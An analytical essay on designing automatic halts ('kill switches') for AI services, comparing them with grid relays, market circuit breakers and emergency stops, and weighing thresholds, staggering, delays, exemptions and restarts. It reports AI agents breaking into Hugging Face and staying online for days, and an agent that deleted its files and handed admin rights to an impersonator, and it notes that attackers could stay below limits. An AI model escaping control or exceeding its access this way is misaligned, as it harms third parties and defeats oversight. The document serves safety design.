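If an unneeded halt costs $10 million and a missed one costs $1 billion, the provider should halt when the probability that a halt is needed reaches about 1%. If disruption to other services raises the cost of an unneeded halt to $200 million, that threshold rises to about 17%. If a missed halt costs $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2%, even with the disruption included. The disruption therefore justifies a higher threshold in some cases, but it doesn't justify having no trigger.

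Backup relays usually limit the consequences of a missed trip. An AI agent that nobody stops could steal data or damage systems belonging to people who never used the service. In the worst cases that Gruetzemacher considers, people could not regain control. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely such cases are or how much harm they would do, so the formula shows only how strongly the choice depends on those two values.

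The strongest argument for automatic triggers is that people with the authority to act have acted too slowly or not at all. In 1965 and 1977 operators in New York were slow to cut off customers, and in 2003 nobody shed the 1,500 MW of load that would have averted the blackout. New England survived that blackout partly because relays cut load before its operators acted.

Perez found the same problem elsewhere. In February 2026 a man caught in an escalator near Boston lay there for more than 20 minutes while passengers walked by a marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and in about 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. This figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop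 a system, because an early stop that prevents harm rarely enters a database of harmful incidents. In the incidents involving robots, vehicles and agents, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop, and a trigger does not help without that ability.

AI systems can also act much faster than a grid operator has to. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were on the internet for four days, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, the extra two and a half hours would have been enough time for 90,000 actions at ten a second.

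A person with a veto does not reliably stop an automatic system from acting on a false alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a US missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Automatic action followed by prompt human review is easier to defend for an AI halt because a provider can usually undo an unneeded halt, whereas a missile launch is irreversible.

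A halt can also change behaviour before it happens, which a relay cannot do to a power line. On 1 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day at 7%. The index fell 7% on 4 January and again on 7 January. On the second day it reached the 7% limit one minute after trading resumed, DW reported, and trading was suspended at 9:58 a.m. (HKEX, *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement*, 2016). The regulator then withdrew the breaker, saying that its negative effect had outweighed the positive (Lee and Shen, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). One possible explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders who fear being locked in sell before the halt and so drive prices towards the limit. *Herding boosts too-connected-to-fail risk in stock market of China*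 (2017) also says that the pause intensified the panic. But prices were already falling, and *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus on whether price limits attract trading or calm it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports a calming effect. The breaker may therefore have hastened the fall without causing it. If customers of an AI service expected a halt based on total use, they might likewise rush to submit work and so trigger the halt. A halt triggered by one agent's forbidden action would not have this problem.

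### Design options and their costs

Providers can reduce a service in steps, much as a grid sheds load, instead of stopping it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes this for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The first steps would raise transaction costs or limit the request rates of particular agents, and the last would pause all non-essential activity. If three equal providers each ran at 80% of capacity, one could stop half its work without overloading the other two. But the dangerous agent may be in the half that continues, so removing abilities first is often better. For example, a provider could cut off agents' internet access and payments while the model goes on answering questions. However, engineers have to build and test every intermediate state, and a model that can only write text can still mislead its reader.

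Staggered thresholds help only if each halt relieves the condition that triggers the next one, as with the staggered cut-off frequencies of Germany's solar inverters. The three services in the table above also had staggered limits, but each halt sent more flagged requests to the others, so all three stopped. Staggering suits problems such as an overloaded database that many agents share. If an attack works on every copy of a model, staggering leaves the copies with the loosest limit exposed for longest, and attackers would probably move to them.

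A short delay can prevent many false halts. Suppose a monitor checks an agent every minute and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time. It would wrongly halt the agent about 14 times a day. If a halt required three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, a false halt would happen about once in two years. However, the two-minute delay would also let a dangerous agent take 1,200 more actions at ten a second. The provider can reduce this risk by holding back the agent's outgoing actions after the first alarm and releasing them if the next check is clean. This works for an agent writing software, but less well for one whose actions can't be delayed.

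Some users, such as hospitals and emergency services, may need protection from a general halt. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes the security executive Darren Guccione, who expects smaller companies to be most exposed because many depend on the same models. To exempt essential users, the provider has to verify who they are, and attackers will try to impersonate them. If the fault is in the model itself, an exemption also leaves the danger in place. A separate, simpler model held in reserve would be safer, but someone has to pay for capacity that is usually idle and check regularly that the model can do the work.

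Providers could also review their settings jointly. An independent body could collect each provider's busiest-hour utilisation, automatic limits and response to overload, then simulate a halt at each provider in turn. This would be equivalent to an N-1 study, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends simulations of AI networks for similar reasons. A joint review would probably be a better use of regulators' time than approving every limit, because companies change their software far more often than utilities change relay settings. The main drawback is that competitors would have to reveal their spare capacity, and attackers who learned the limits could stay just below them or trigger halts on purpose.

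Deliberate false halts are a realistic worry. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs authentication, but slow checks defeat the purpose of an emergency stop.

Gruetzemacher would make every circuit breaker disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. This protects against an attacker who disables the breaker, but it also lets a simple defect cause an outage. The Oregon relay that tripped in 1996 because of a corroded connector worked this way. Requiring a second, independent signal would reduce such false halts, but it would also miss some real dangers.

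Restarting is the least developed part of planning for AI halts. Perez surveyed forty AI governance documents and found that seven contain binding requirements on stopping, but none fully sets out how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when to resume. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until operators verify that the threat is gone. A provider could then readmit customers in groups so that the backlog does not arrive all at once.

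Rehearsals cost money and can disrupt customers. A drill on a few servers is cheap and may expose a broken stop mechanism, but it won't reproduce the backlog of a full restart. A drill on the whole service would reproduce that backlog, so a provider might hold one at night and warn customers first. After the death near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes.
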